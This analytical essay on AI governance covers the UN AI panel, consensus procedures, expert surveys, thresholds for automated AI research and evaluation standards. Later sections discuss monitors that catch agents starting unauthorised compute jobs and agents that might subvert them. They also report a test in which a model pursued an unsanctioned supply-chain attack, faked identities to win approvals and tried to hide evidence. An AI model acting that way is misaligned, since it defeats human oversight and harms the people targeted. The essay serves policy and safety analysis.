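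The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), had suggested a compromise in which companies would sit on a separate advisory council and no working group would include more than three experts with ties to industry. A total ban would have excluded some people with inside experience of frontier development. Four of 40 members are also too few to dictate a consensus. But the preliminary report does not show who drafted which part, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company's employee wrote about that company's products.

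The criticism that the panel smoothed over disagreement is half right. Tucker and colleagues quote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", but the actual wording is that no member "is expected to" do so, which is a much more ordinary statement for a committee. The panel does present conflicting research. It sets a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young American workers in exposed jobs beside Danish data that show almost no effect, and it reports economic forecasts that differ by a factor of ten. But it leaves out any disagreement among its own members, and there must have been some on a panel that included people from industry, human rights and AI safety.

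Their third charge, that the panel warns against relying on developers' evidence and then relies on it, is mostly correct. The clearest case is a two-page box on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, on the security blog flyingpenguin, traces the box to two Anthropic pages and a post by Mozilla, which makes Firefox and took part in Anthropic's programme for the model. This slightly overstates the case, because the box cites the Mozilla post, a third source on physical threats and only one of the two Anthropic pages. The box's claims about newly discovered software flaws still come from the model's developer and a partner.

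Mozilla's evidence deserves some weight because Mozilla knows how many bugs it fixed in its own browser. It is hard to see what else the panel could have used, since Anthropic had restricted access to the model and few outsiders could check its claims. The panel could at least have said in the text that the figures came from the developer. Elsewhere it draws on outside groups such as METR and Epoch AI, whose measurements Tucker and colleagues call "developer-adjacent". That label seems unfair because these groups test models they did not build, although they too need companies to give them access.

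Tucker and colleagues make two other, weaker complaints. They say that the panel puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and treats everyday harms and inequality much more thinly. Yet five of the eight parts of the panel's main chapter on evidence cover inequalities between languages and regions, gaps in capacity between countries, local conditions, disinformation and human rights. They also say it is unclear whether governments can filter the panel's conclusions. According to the report, the panel had full discretion over its content, and the FAQ rules out UN approval.

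Governments' worry about the UN's own staff is better founded. According to Oweke, governments did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, because UN agencies with competing mandates on AI might try to use the panel to strengthen their own positions. That office now coordinates the secretariat anyway. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the three editors from the UN University answer to the panel on matters of substance.

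On 25 September, four days after the panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. If it did, it went further than its earlier assurances about disclosure and gave much more force to the Umeå researchers' demand for published declarations.

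The alleged ties do not show that any donor changed a finding. They are to people who funded the companies, not to the companies themselves, and nobody has identified a sentence in either document that a funder influenced. The September brief's criticism of OpenAI is only weak evidence of independence, because somebody with money in one developer might welcome criticism of another. Without the declarations, an outsider can neither confirm nor dismiss the suspicion, which is a problem for a body whose only power is that people believe it.

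### What an assessment gives to a standard

The UN panel's report would help in writing a standard for human oversight of AI agents. The panel finds that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including the model's tools, surroundings and users, rather than the model alone, which would help define the standard's scope. Requiring a person to approve every step an agent takes would be a poor rule, because the panel finds that a reviewer at every step does not automatically improve the outcome. It suggests assigning people to tasks with high uncertainty or ethical stakes, and to those that no automatic check can yet verify.

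The committee would then have no further guidance. The panel observes that nobody has yet turned oversight into a measurable requirement that specifies when a person intervenes, what must be reversible and who is accountable. It does not say how many seconds an operator should be given to stop an agent, or how often a safeguard may fail before a company must withdraw a product. Choosing such numbers, like setting a radiation dose limit, means deciding how much harm to accept, and neither panel has a mandate to do so.

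An assessment also gives governments a source to cite. The panel reports that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance, and that even most rich countries lack the technical staff to keep up. A ministry with no AI specialists can now refer to a UN document when a developer assures it that existing safeguards are adequate. This benefit is the most vulnerable to the dispute over interests, because a company's lawyers can cite that dispute in response.

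The largest gap is in the evidence. UNSCEAR had publicly funded survivor studies, but Bengio's two bodies have to rely on whatever the developers and a few outside testers have published, and both say openly in their 2026 reports that this is not enough. At the July launch, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised its first comprehensive report for 2027. The panel may consult outside experts informally in the meantime, but its mandate doesn't require developers to answer. Without any new powers, it could still ask each company for specific test results and publish a list of unanswered requests. The list would show the people writing standards which results they still lack and which companies hold them.

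## How a body of experts reaches agreement

Experts who have reviewed the evidence still need a way to settle their disagreements. The UN panel published its report by "broad consensus" but did not say how many members had to agree. Older bodies have more explicit rules, which differ in how much opposition it takes to block a text and in whether readers can find out that anyone objected.

### Four ways to end an argument

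At ISO, consensus means general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee must also try to reconcile conflicting views. Its leaders have to interpret "sustained" and "important". A delegate who objects and then gives way does not block a standard, but a group of large companies that keeps objecting might. National standards bodies then vote on the draft, which needs two-thirds of the participating members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. Objectors therefore have real power before publication but almost none afterwards, because the published standard does not record who opposed it or why.

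The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the technical rules for exchanging data over the internet, has no formal membership and avoids voting. Anyone can join a working group, whose chairs look for "rough consensus". Pete Resnick explained in a 2014 memo, *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, that the group must address every objection but need not accommodate it. If five engineers have found a real flaw, there is no rough consensus, even if a hundred others like the design. There may be once the hundred have properly answered the objection, even if the five are still unhappy. This protects a minority with a good argument better than a vote would. It also relies heavily on the chairs' judgement and on the engineers' habit of building a thing to see whether it works, a test that can't settle arguments about frontier safeguards as easily.

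*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the IPCC separates agreement among scientists from agreement among governments. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau picks the authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, genders and disciplines. The authors discuss the evidence until they agree, without voting. Where they cannot agree, they express the uncertainty in fixed terms tied to numerical likelihoods, and they may set out rival interpretations. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. The procedure is slow, but once a summary is approved, governments are not supposed to reopen it in later climate negotiations.

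Critics of the IPCC have complained that its search for consensus favours numerical estimates of expected outcomes and plays down extreme possibilities, which are harder to agree on. That would be a serious defect in a body for frontier AI because, as Bommasani points out, AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

A Delphi study is a structured survey in which experts answer the same questions separately, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the others, and the written reasons show where people disagreed only because they read a question differently. The study does not need to end in agreement, and any remaining disagreement appears as a spread in the results.

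Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, took 272 AI experts through three rounds of this process in late 2025. They counted a rating as a consensus if 90% of answers fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale. The experts rated how vulnerable seven groups, such as developers and users, were to each of 24 risks. They reached consensus 81% of the time when the median was "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable". The scale explains part of this gap, because the median can be the top rating only if at least half the experts chose it. The experts also mostly agreed that the developers of general-purpose models, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, bore the main responsibility. But when each expert chose the three risks that worried them most, even the most common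 choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists.

The study also shows how people can agree on a number without agreeing on what it measures. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so two experts who both answered 20% may have had very different events in mind. The average fell to 12% with "pragmatic mitigations". Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept that phrase vague, and they acknowledge that each expert may have imagined different policies.

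### Nine experts and one number

An invented example shows how much the decision rule can matter. Nine experts are writing a standard that will require a safeguard once a model can complete tasks of a certain length on its own. They measure a task's length by the hours a skilled person would need to complete it. The longest tasks they would each allow without the safeguard are 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 40, 80 and 160 hours.

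Suppose each expert accepts any limit stricter than their own but none looser. The first three rules in the table then select the loosest limit that enough experts accept, and the last averages their answers.

| Rule | Limit in hours | Experts who accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 2 | 9 |
| Two-thirds support | 8 | 6 |
| Majority | 12 | 5 |
| Mean of all answers | 36.4 | 3 |

The mean does badly because a few large answers pull it up to a level that six of the nine experts reject. If the expert who said 160 had said 1,600, the mean would have risen to about 196 hours, more than any of the other eight proposed, and the other three limits would not have changed. When a body averages its members' answers, a member can therefore gain more influence over the result by exaggerating.

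The assumption that everyone tolerates a stricter limit is optimistic. Safeguards cost money and slow people down, and someone who sees no danger below 40 hours may think an 8-hour limit is a serious mistake. Suppose the experts who named 40, 80 and 160 also object to any limit under 24 hours. Those three would object to a 2-hour limit. They would also object to an 8-hour limit, as would the experts who named 2, 4 and 6, because they would consider it too loose. A 24-hour limit would satisfy the first three but not the other six.

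Every limit draws objections from at least three of the committee's nine members. A third of the committee is surely an important part of it, so a rule that forbids sustained opposition from any important part produces no standard. The draft would also fail ISO's ballot, which allows no more than a quarter of the votes to be negative.

Deadlock favors the members who want a loose limit. Without a standard there is no limit at all, which suits the expert who named 160 hours much better than the one who named 2. Members who want a strict limit therefore have more reason to give way. A company that would prefer no limit can prevent one if it has enough allies to keep objecting.

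The other procedures would handle the nine experts' disagreement differently. An IETF chair would ask for reasons. If the expert who proposed 160 hours argued that tests of long tasks were too unreliable to support a limit, the group would have to answer the point. If the only argument was that an employer would find 8 hours inconvenient, the chair could note it and move on. A round of Delphi might reveal that the expert who proposed 160 hours had assumed someone would check the model's work before using it, and that expert's answer might fall to 16 hours once the question was clearer. A panel like the IPCC could report that the proposed limits ranged from 2 to 160 hours. All nine experts could agree to that statement, but it would not give developers a limit to follow.

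### How many opinions a panel contains

Agreement among experts is persuasive because it seems unlikely that so many people would make the same mistake. It is much more likely if they have all read the same few papers or work for the same few companies. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out the size of this effect in 1985. Suppose that the errors of n experts are all of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The average of their estimates is then only as precise as the average of this many fully independent ones:

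n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each estimate has an error variance of v and the errors are independent, averaging n of them reduces the variance to v/n. If each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because averaging does not cancel the shared part of the error. Setting this equal to v/m and solving for m gives the effective number of experts.

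If the correlation between experts' errors, r, is 0.3, a panel of 40 counts as about 3 independent experts, since 40 / (1 + 39 × 0.3) = 3.1. Doubling the panel to 80 raises this only to 3.2. The limit is 1/r, or 3.3, so four experts with independent errors would do better than any larger panel with this correlation. If r were 0.1, the original 40 would count as about 8.

Nobody seems to have measured r for experts on frontier AI, and 0.3 is only an illustration. But r probably isn't small, because a few developers hold so much of the evidence and expertise. Adding members to a panel does little about this, and an expert with different data would help more than dozens who have read the same company reports.

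The formula also points to a weakness in Delphi studies. Experts who change their answers because they have read a better argument will make smaller errors, while those who change them to match the group will make errors that are more alike. The spread of answers narrows in both cases, and the final round alone does not show which has happened. Organisers should therefore publish the earlier answers and the reasons for each change.

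### What surveys of AI experts have found

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, was an early survey on safety practice, conducted in 2023. It asked 92 experts from leading AI developers, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what those developers should do. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with every statement. Some 98% supported risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and third-party audits, among other measures. This agreement is impressive, but support for outside audits leaves open what the auditors may see, which people were arguing about at OpenAI three years later.

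*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts, who rated 27 measures against four kinds of risk mentioned in the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The experts thought that a wide range of the measures would be effective and technically feasible. The organisers had selected them for recognised contributions to their fields, such as influential publications, while aiming for a spread of countries and institutions. Academics made up 40.8% of the sample and staff of non-profit organisations 39.5%. Only six people (7.9%) came from industry, so the result is weak evidence of whether those who would have to carry out the measures think them feasible. Approval of a long list is also little help to a regulator that has the staff to enforce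 only a few measures and must choose among them.

Neither survey explains why experts disagree. Field (2025) studied this question in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part.

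Their answers formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off one that misbehaved, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. The rest saw advanced AI as closer to an agent and expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

A carefully worded consensus statement could easily hide these differences. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but a body that announced the first as its consensus would misrepresent what its members think.

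Field suggests that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21% of respondents had a fair knowledge of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different aims tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

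Unfamiliarity probably does not explain much. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, so the causation may run the other way. Field's experiment offers little support for the explanation either. Respondents read either one of three short warnings about advanced technology or a news article that served as a control, and their views barely changed when they answered the questions again. A single short passage can teach only so much, but sceptics who merely lacked information might have shifted a little more.

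The sample also limits what anyone can conclude, because nine in ten of the people Field contacted did not take part, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Still, if the two clusters are real, they matter for the nine experts above, because somebody who believes people can always switch a model off has little reason to want an early limit, and better measurements of task length will not change that.

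### The proposal to use NeurIPS

Bommasani wants the NeurIPS conference to lead the search for consensus on AI policy. Writing before the UN created its panel, he argues that many institutions produce evidence and that the International AI Safety Report summarises it well, but that nobody has an established process for forming a consensus from it. Such a process needs legitimacy among scientists, who must be able to take part, and credibility with outsiders, who must believe that nobody coerced the result. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, and it has an excellent scientific reputation. He finds government summits too political. In 2023, the American vice-president called for action on the full spectrum of AI risk, and in 2025 her successor told another summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

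Bommasani proposes three inexpensive trials: a working group that meets all year, a track for papers that try to build consensus, and debates at the conference with surveys before and after. He would begin with narrow questions, such as which tests of AI models are valid and reliable enough for a regulator to use, and how a law should decide which models to cover. An executive order under President Biden used a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, but researchers disagree about whether computing power is a good enough proxy for risk.

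The choice of questions is the best part of the proposal, because scientists can say a good deal about whether a test measures what it is meant to measure without first agreeing on how much regulation they want. Bommasani also points out that people who disagree about a risk can sometimes agree on how to measure it.

The case for NeurIPS itself is weaker. Among the academics in Field's sample, which was drawn mostly from NeurIPS authors, 63% had never heard of scalable oversight or had only heard of it. Broad participation would bring in many machine learning experts who know little about the safeguards under discussion. A small working group could avoid this problem but would give up much of the reach that made NeurIPS attractive.

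Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on industry funding and that many of its leaders and attendees come from industry. He thinks it could manage these ties in much the same way it manages conflicts of interest in paper review. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to someone else. If a large share of the relevant experts work for developers or take their money, there may not be enough others to judge the question.

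He also leaves out the decision rule. He admires the IPCC for relying on discussion instead of votes, but does not say who would declare that NeurIPS had reached a consensus, or how much opposition it could ignore. The surveys would be worth running anyway, because they would show how much agreement exists before anyone claims to speak for the field.

### A statement with 22 authors

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues warned in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems might soon do most of the work of developing better AI systems. Progress that would otherwise take years could then happen in months or less. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. The last three signed in a personal capacity, according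 to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

Their argument depends on whether extra research labour produces new ideas faster than new ideas become harder to find. They express this as a ratio, the returns to research effort. Fully automated research speeds up if the ratio is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below 1. Published estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. At the average of those estimates, each doubling in the quality of AI software would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress by then would be more than ten times faster than today.

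Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation ignores shortages of computing power and data, and that for two of the three areas the 90% interval extends below 1. They conclude that an intelligence explosion is possible and that the stakes justify preparing for one. They say governments should consider, among other things, requiring companies to report how much of their research they have automated, placing auditors inside the companies, and limiting how fast capabilities may grow.

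Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, accurately presented the paper as a warning from "AI pioneers", but the paper does not show a consensus among AI researchers. Measuring consensus would require defining who counts as an AI researcher, choosing people without regard to their opinions, and reporting how many disagreed. Everyone who signs a joint paper has agreed to its text, so their unanimity is no evidence of how many others would have refused.

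Chan and colleagues do not explain how the group formed or settled disagreements. Seven of the 22 had already signed a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. Yann LeCun, whom journalists often group with Hinton and Bengio as a "godfather" of AI, did not take part, as HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* noted. He may have declined or not been asked.

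Broader evidence suggests that the field is divided. In a large 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, 53% thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*. Opinion may well have changed since, because AI systems now do far more of the research. But the report from a July 2025 expert workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, still described a split between observers who expected rapid acceleration and others who saw a mundane extension of existing software tools.

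The paper's 22 signatories should not count as 22 separate confirmations. The figures on automation come largely from the developers, and Clark is an author of one of the reports the paper cites for them. The main evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion is a theoretical model by four economists and researchers, two of whom, Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek, also signed the paper.

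A chosen group can still know things that a representative one does not. Pachocki and Clark can see how far automation has gone inside their own companies, and they signed a paper proposing reports and limits that would apply to those companies. Twenty-two researchers picked at random from a conference would represent the field better but would know much less about that automation.

Invited groups can also be more open about how they were formed. *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza, 2025) explains who invited just over two dozen experts to two retreats on AI in scientific research. It lists the participants and prints the background papers alongside the resulting statement, so a reader can compare who attended with who signed. This shows whose agreement the statement records, though it doesn't make the group representative.

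Chan and colleagues probably also found it easier to agree because they propose that governments consider limits on the growth of capabilities without proposing what the limits should be. Their evidence suggests that a standards committee would have to choose quickly. They report that the length of task AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that rate, AI systems would pass from the strictest of the nine invented limits to the loosest in about 19 months, and from the 8 hours that two-thirds of the experts accept to the majority's 12 in less than two months.

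## Turning broad agreement into requirements that can be tested

In March 2024, scientists from China and several Western countries met in Beijing as part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The participants, who included winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, agreed on a red line: AI systems may improve themselves or one another only if people have explicitly approved this and help with it. Chan and colleagues warned about this kind of automated research two and a half years later.

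Nobody could audit a company against that sentence, because it doesn't define what counts as approval. Engineers already use AI to write code for the next model, and someone has presumably approved this. If a manager's signature at the start of a six-month project is enough, no company will cross the line, but if a person has to approve each change an AI system makes, many companies probably crossed it long ago.

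Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to close this gap in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. The paper came out of a two-day workshop of 20 people from universities, industry, civil society and policymaking. The group reached general agreement on how the danger might arise, on two thresholds and on four safeguards.

### From a red line to a threshold

The workshop first had to define its terms. In the paper, AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering" once a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. Suppose a company's output is 100, and it would fall to 60 without the agents or to 70 without half of those staff. The company has crossed the first threshold, because giving up the agents would reduce output by 40 and the layoffs would reduce it by 30.

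The definition is clever because it avoids arguments about what share of a job an agent has done. But no company will run either experiment, so both numbers must be estimated, and they depend on details the definition leaves open. Laying off the least productive half would reduce output much less than laying off a random half. Engineers who lost their agents might produce very little in the first week and then recover by the third month. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could choose assumptions that kept it there.

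AI agents cross the second threshold when they can improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, with little computing power and little human help. Clymer and colleagues roughly define "quickly" as within about a year, "little" computing power as less than 100 times what leading developers use for training, and "little" human help as a handful of people with generic technical skills. "Catastrophic" means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Experts can gather evidence on how fast agents improve and what they need, but they have no special insight into whether the line should be at tens of millions of deaths or at one million, the figure used in Saeri and colleagues' survey. A system that could kill two million people might fall below the paper's line, though presumably nobody at the workshop would have called that acceptable.

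To measure the first threshold, the paper suggests tracking how much code agents write on their own, whether they can do tasks that take human researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them. For the second, it adds controlled trials of how much agents speed up employees, and the rate of progress on tests of dangerous capabilities. It gives no value at which any of these measures should cause concern. Clymer and colleagues decline to propose any metric for the second threshold, because a developer may not be able to tell whether a run of improvement will continue or fade. They call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

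The safeguards are more concrete. Before the first threshold, developers should understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even when agents do the work, and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. Before the second, they should be ready to tell their home governments quickly about potentially catastrophic risks and to prevent the theft of critical software, including by the AI systems.

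The Beijing red line was a prohibition, whereas the four safeguards are conditions under which a company may go ahead. A developer that met all four could still let its agents redesign their successors. Conditions are probably more realistic than a prohibition, and a developer that understands what its agents are doing is safer than one that has only signed a form. But whether to allow the activity at all is a value judgement, which the workshop seems to have made in passing.

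Clymer and colleagues warned in April 2025 that most safety practices take over two years to prepare, and projected that agents might complete week-long software tasks by early 2027. A company that began preparing on the day of publication would have had no time to spare.

### A requirement that an auditor could check

Detecting misused computing power is probably the easiest of the four safeguards to test. The table below shows how it could be written as a requirement, using invented numbers.

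| Step | Hypothetical requirement | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Define the term | An unauthorised job is one that an AI agent starts and no named employee has approved | Whether one approval may cover many jobs |
| Measure the capability | The length of research task that the developer's best agent completes 80% of the time | How reliable an agent must be before it counts as capable |
| Set the threshold | 8 hours | How early to impose the cost |
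| Name the safeguard | A monitor that alerts a person within an hour to any unauthorised job using over 0.1% of the developer's computing power | How much misuse to overlook |
| Require evidence | An outside evaluator plants unauthorised jobs, and the monitor misses none | How often the monitor may fail |

The last row requires calculating how many unauthorised jobs the evaluator should plant. If the monitor misses a proportion p of unauthorised jobs, its chance of catching all n planted ones is (1 − p)^n. The evaluator needs an n large enough that a monitor with an unacceptable p would pass by luck no more than 5% of the time. If the developer is allowed to miss one job in 20, 0.95^n must be at most 0.05, which requires 59 planted jobs. A limit of one in 100 requires 299, and one in 1,000 requires 2,995.

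A statistician can supply that formula, but it does not help anyone choose between one in 20 and one in 1,000. The evaluator can also plant only the kinds of job that people think of, and an agent might hide a job more skilfully. Clymer and colleagues want monitoring to withstand agents that try to subvert it, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy. A better test would use a capable agent to hide the jobs, although the result would depend on how hard that agent tried.

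### Industries in which a government chose the number

Civil aviation provides the clearest example of a public authority making this kind of choice. American and European regulators require that any system failure likely to destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which they interpret in their guidance as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

Historically, airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided by 100, which gives one per billion hours for each failure. They acknowledged that the figure of 100 was arbitrary. They had started from a value judgement that new aircraft should be no more dangerous in this respect than those already flying. Once they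 had made it, engineers could design to a number without first agreeing on how many deaths were acceptable.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, was equally open in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It set the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 per year for most workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them by others. Even below those limits, companies must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. The tenfold difference is a value judgement, like the ICRP's separate limits for workers and the public.

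No government seems to have set a comparable number for catastrophic failures of frontier AI, and a very small one would be impossible to check by testing alone. By the same formula, it would take about three billion hours without a failure to show that failures happen less than once in a billion hours. Aviation engineers avoid this problem by multiplying the failure rates of independent systems. If two such systems each fail about once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But two AI monitors built on the same model are likely to miss the same things, so nobody can safely multiply their failure rates.

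A government could still choose how often a monitor may miss an unauthorised job, since tests can verify miss rates of one in 100 or even one in 1,000. This would not settle the larger question, but it would give evaluators a pass mark that neither they nor the company had chosen.

### What the public technical bodies have agreed

Governments have made more progress on how to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes public bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it took its present name and the UK became its coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*,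 a release from the British technology ministry (DSIT).

In February 2026, the Network published eight areas of consensus on automated evaluations, which are repeatable tests that don't need a person to judge each answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains them. The Network agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, and publish enough for others to repeat the work. They should check for faults, for example by reading transcripts of what the model did, and give estimates of uncertainty. They should describe each evaluation separately, write headline findings that a policymaker can understand, and consider how a model behaves in different languages and cultures.

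The remaining area, which matters most for a threshold, is whether to measure a model's best possible performance or its performance in expected use. Evaluators should choose one and adjust their methods accordingly. Suppose an agent can complete 10-hour tasks after an evaluator has spent a month improving its prompts and tools, but only 5-hour tasks without that help. If the threshold for a safeguard is 8 hours, the safeguard applies only if the evaluator measures best possible performance. That seems the right measure for a dangerous capability, because a determined attacker would make the same effort. The Network lets the choice depend on the evaluation's purpose.

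It leaves harder questions open, including whether evaluations should use risk models, which are theories of how the thing being measured could lead to harm. Without such a theory, nobody can explain why an 8-hour threshold is better than a 4-hour one. Members agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but they have not agreed on how. They also have not settled how much to publish when a method could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

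The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the agreement a "preliminary consensus". The Network followed it with a fuller guide, *Best Practice* (2026), which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) dates to 24 July. The Network took seven months to get from a meeting to a guide, which is quick for ten members, and evaluators can use the guide now. But it covers how to run automated tests, and a regulator would still have to decide which results should stop a release.

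UK AISI has also begun work on developers' own practices. On 12 October 2026, it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which gives its view of the emerging challenges facing frontier AI organisations. The institute claims no power to mandate what it recommends. Eastern Eye explains in *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* that the institute, unlike a regulator, neither approves nor bans models. It sees them before release only because developers have agreed to show them.

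AISI can offer experience, including experience of a test that went wrong. Eleven days later it published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an attack on a target through software it relies on. Eastern Eye describes what appears to be the same test, reporting that the model tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and then tried to hide the evidence. The researchers stopped it after about an hour. A standard that requires outsiders to test dangerous capabilities therefore has to include safeguards for the test.

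### The American centre and its mandate

AISI's American counterpart is on its third name. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change presumably follows from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, quoted at length in RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent order directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

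CAISSI sits within NIST and is the AI industry's main point of contact with the federal government. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to develop guidelines, help industry write voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and test models for national security risks. It has the experience to do this well. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often removed or reduced a model's safeguards so that the evaluators could see what it could do.

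Other parts of the mandate are harder to reconcile with scientific work. CAISSI must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure that the United States dominates international standards. These goals don't make its measurements wrong, but they give other members of the Network reason to check whether an American objection to a draft is technical or commercial. CAISSI must also concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The list does not name self-improving AI, and a runaway process would be difficult to demonstrate before it had started.

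CAISSI's most useful contribution to the red line may be its definition of a new term, the "SI control incident". The term appears in ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, which CAISSI published on 16 October with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it means an event in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or controls on the scope of a task or on human oversight. If an outsider tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the guidance treats the agent's actions as instructed, so the attacks on coding agents in the UN panel's report would not count as control incidents, however much damage they did.

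An auditor could apply most of that definition to a company's logs, but people would argue over "significant" and over the inclusion of "implicit" rules, which nobody has written down. Under the practices, a company should also assess the risks before a training run and start or resume the run only when its leadership is satisfied. This settles who decides how much risk is acceptable, but it gives the decision to the people with the most to gain from going ahead.

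### How a threshold can outlive its test

The hypothetical requirement above used the length of task an agent can complete. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this. METR gives a model many tasks, mostly in software, and knows or has estimated how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

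METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time. It gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time since 2024 is 89 days, which matches the three months that Chan and colleagues reported. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and measured at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An evaluator needs enough tasks that the model fails to estimate this length.

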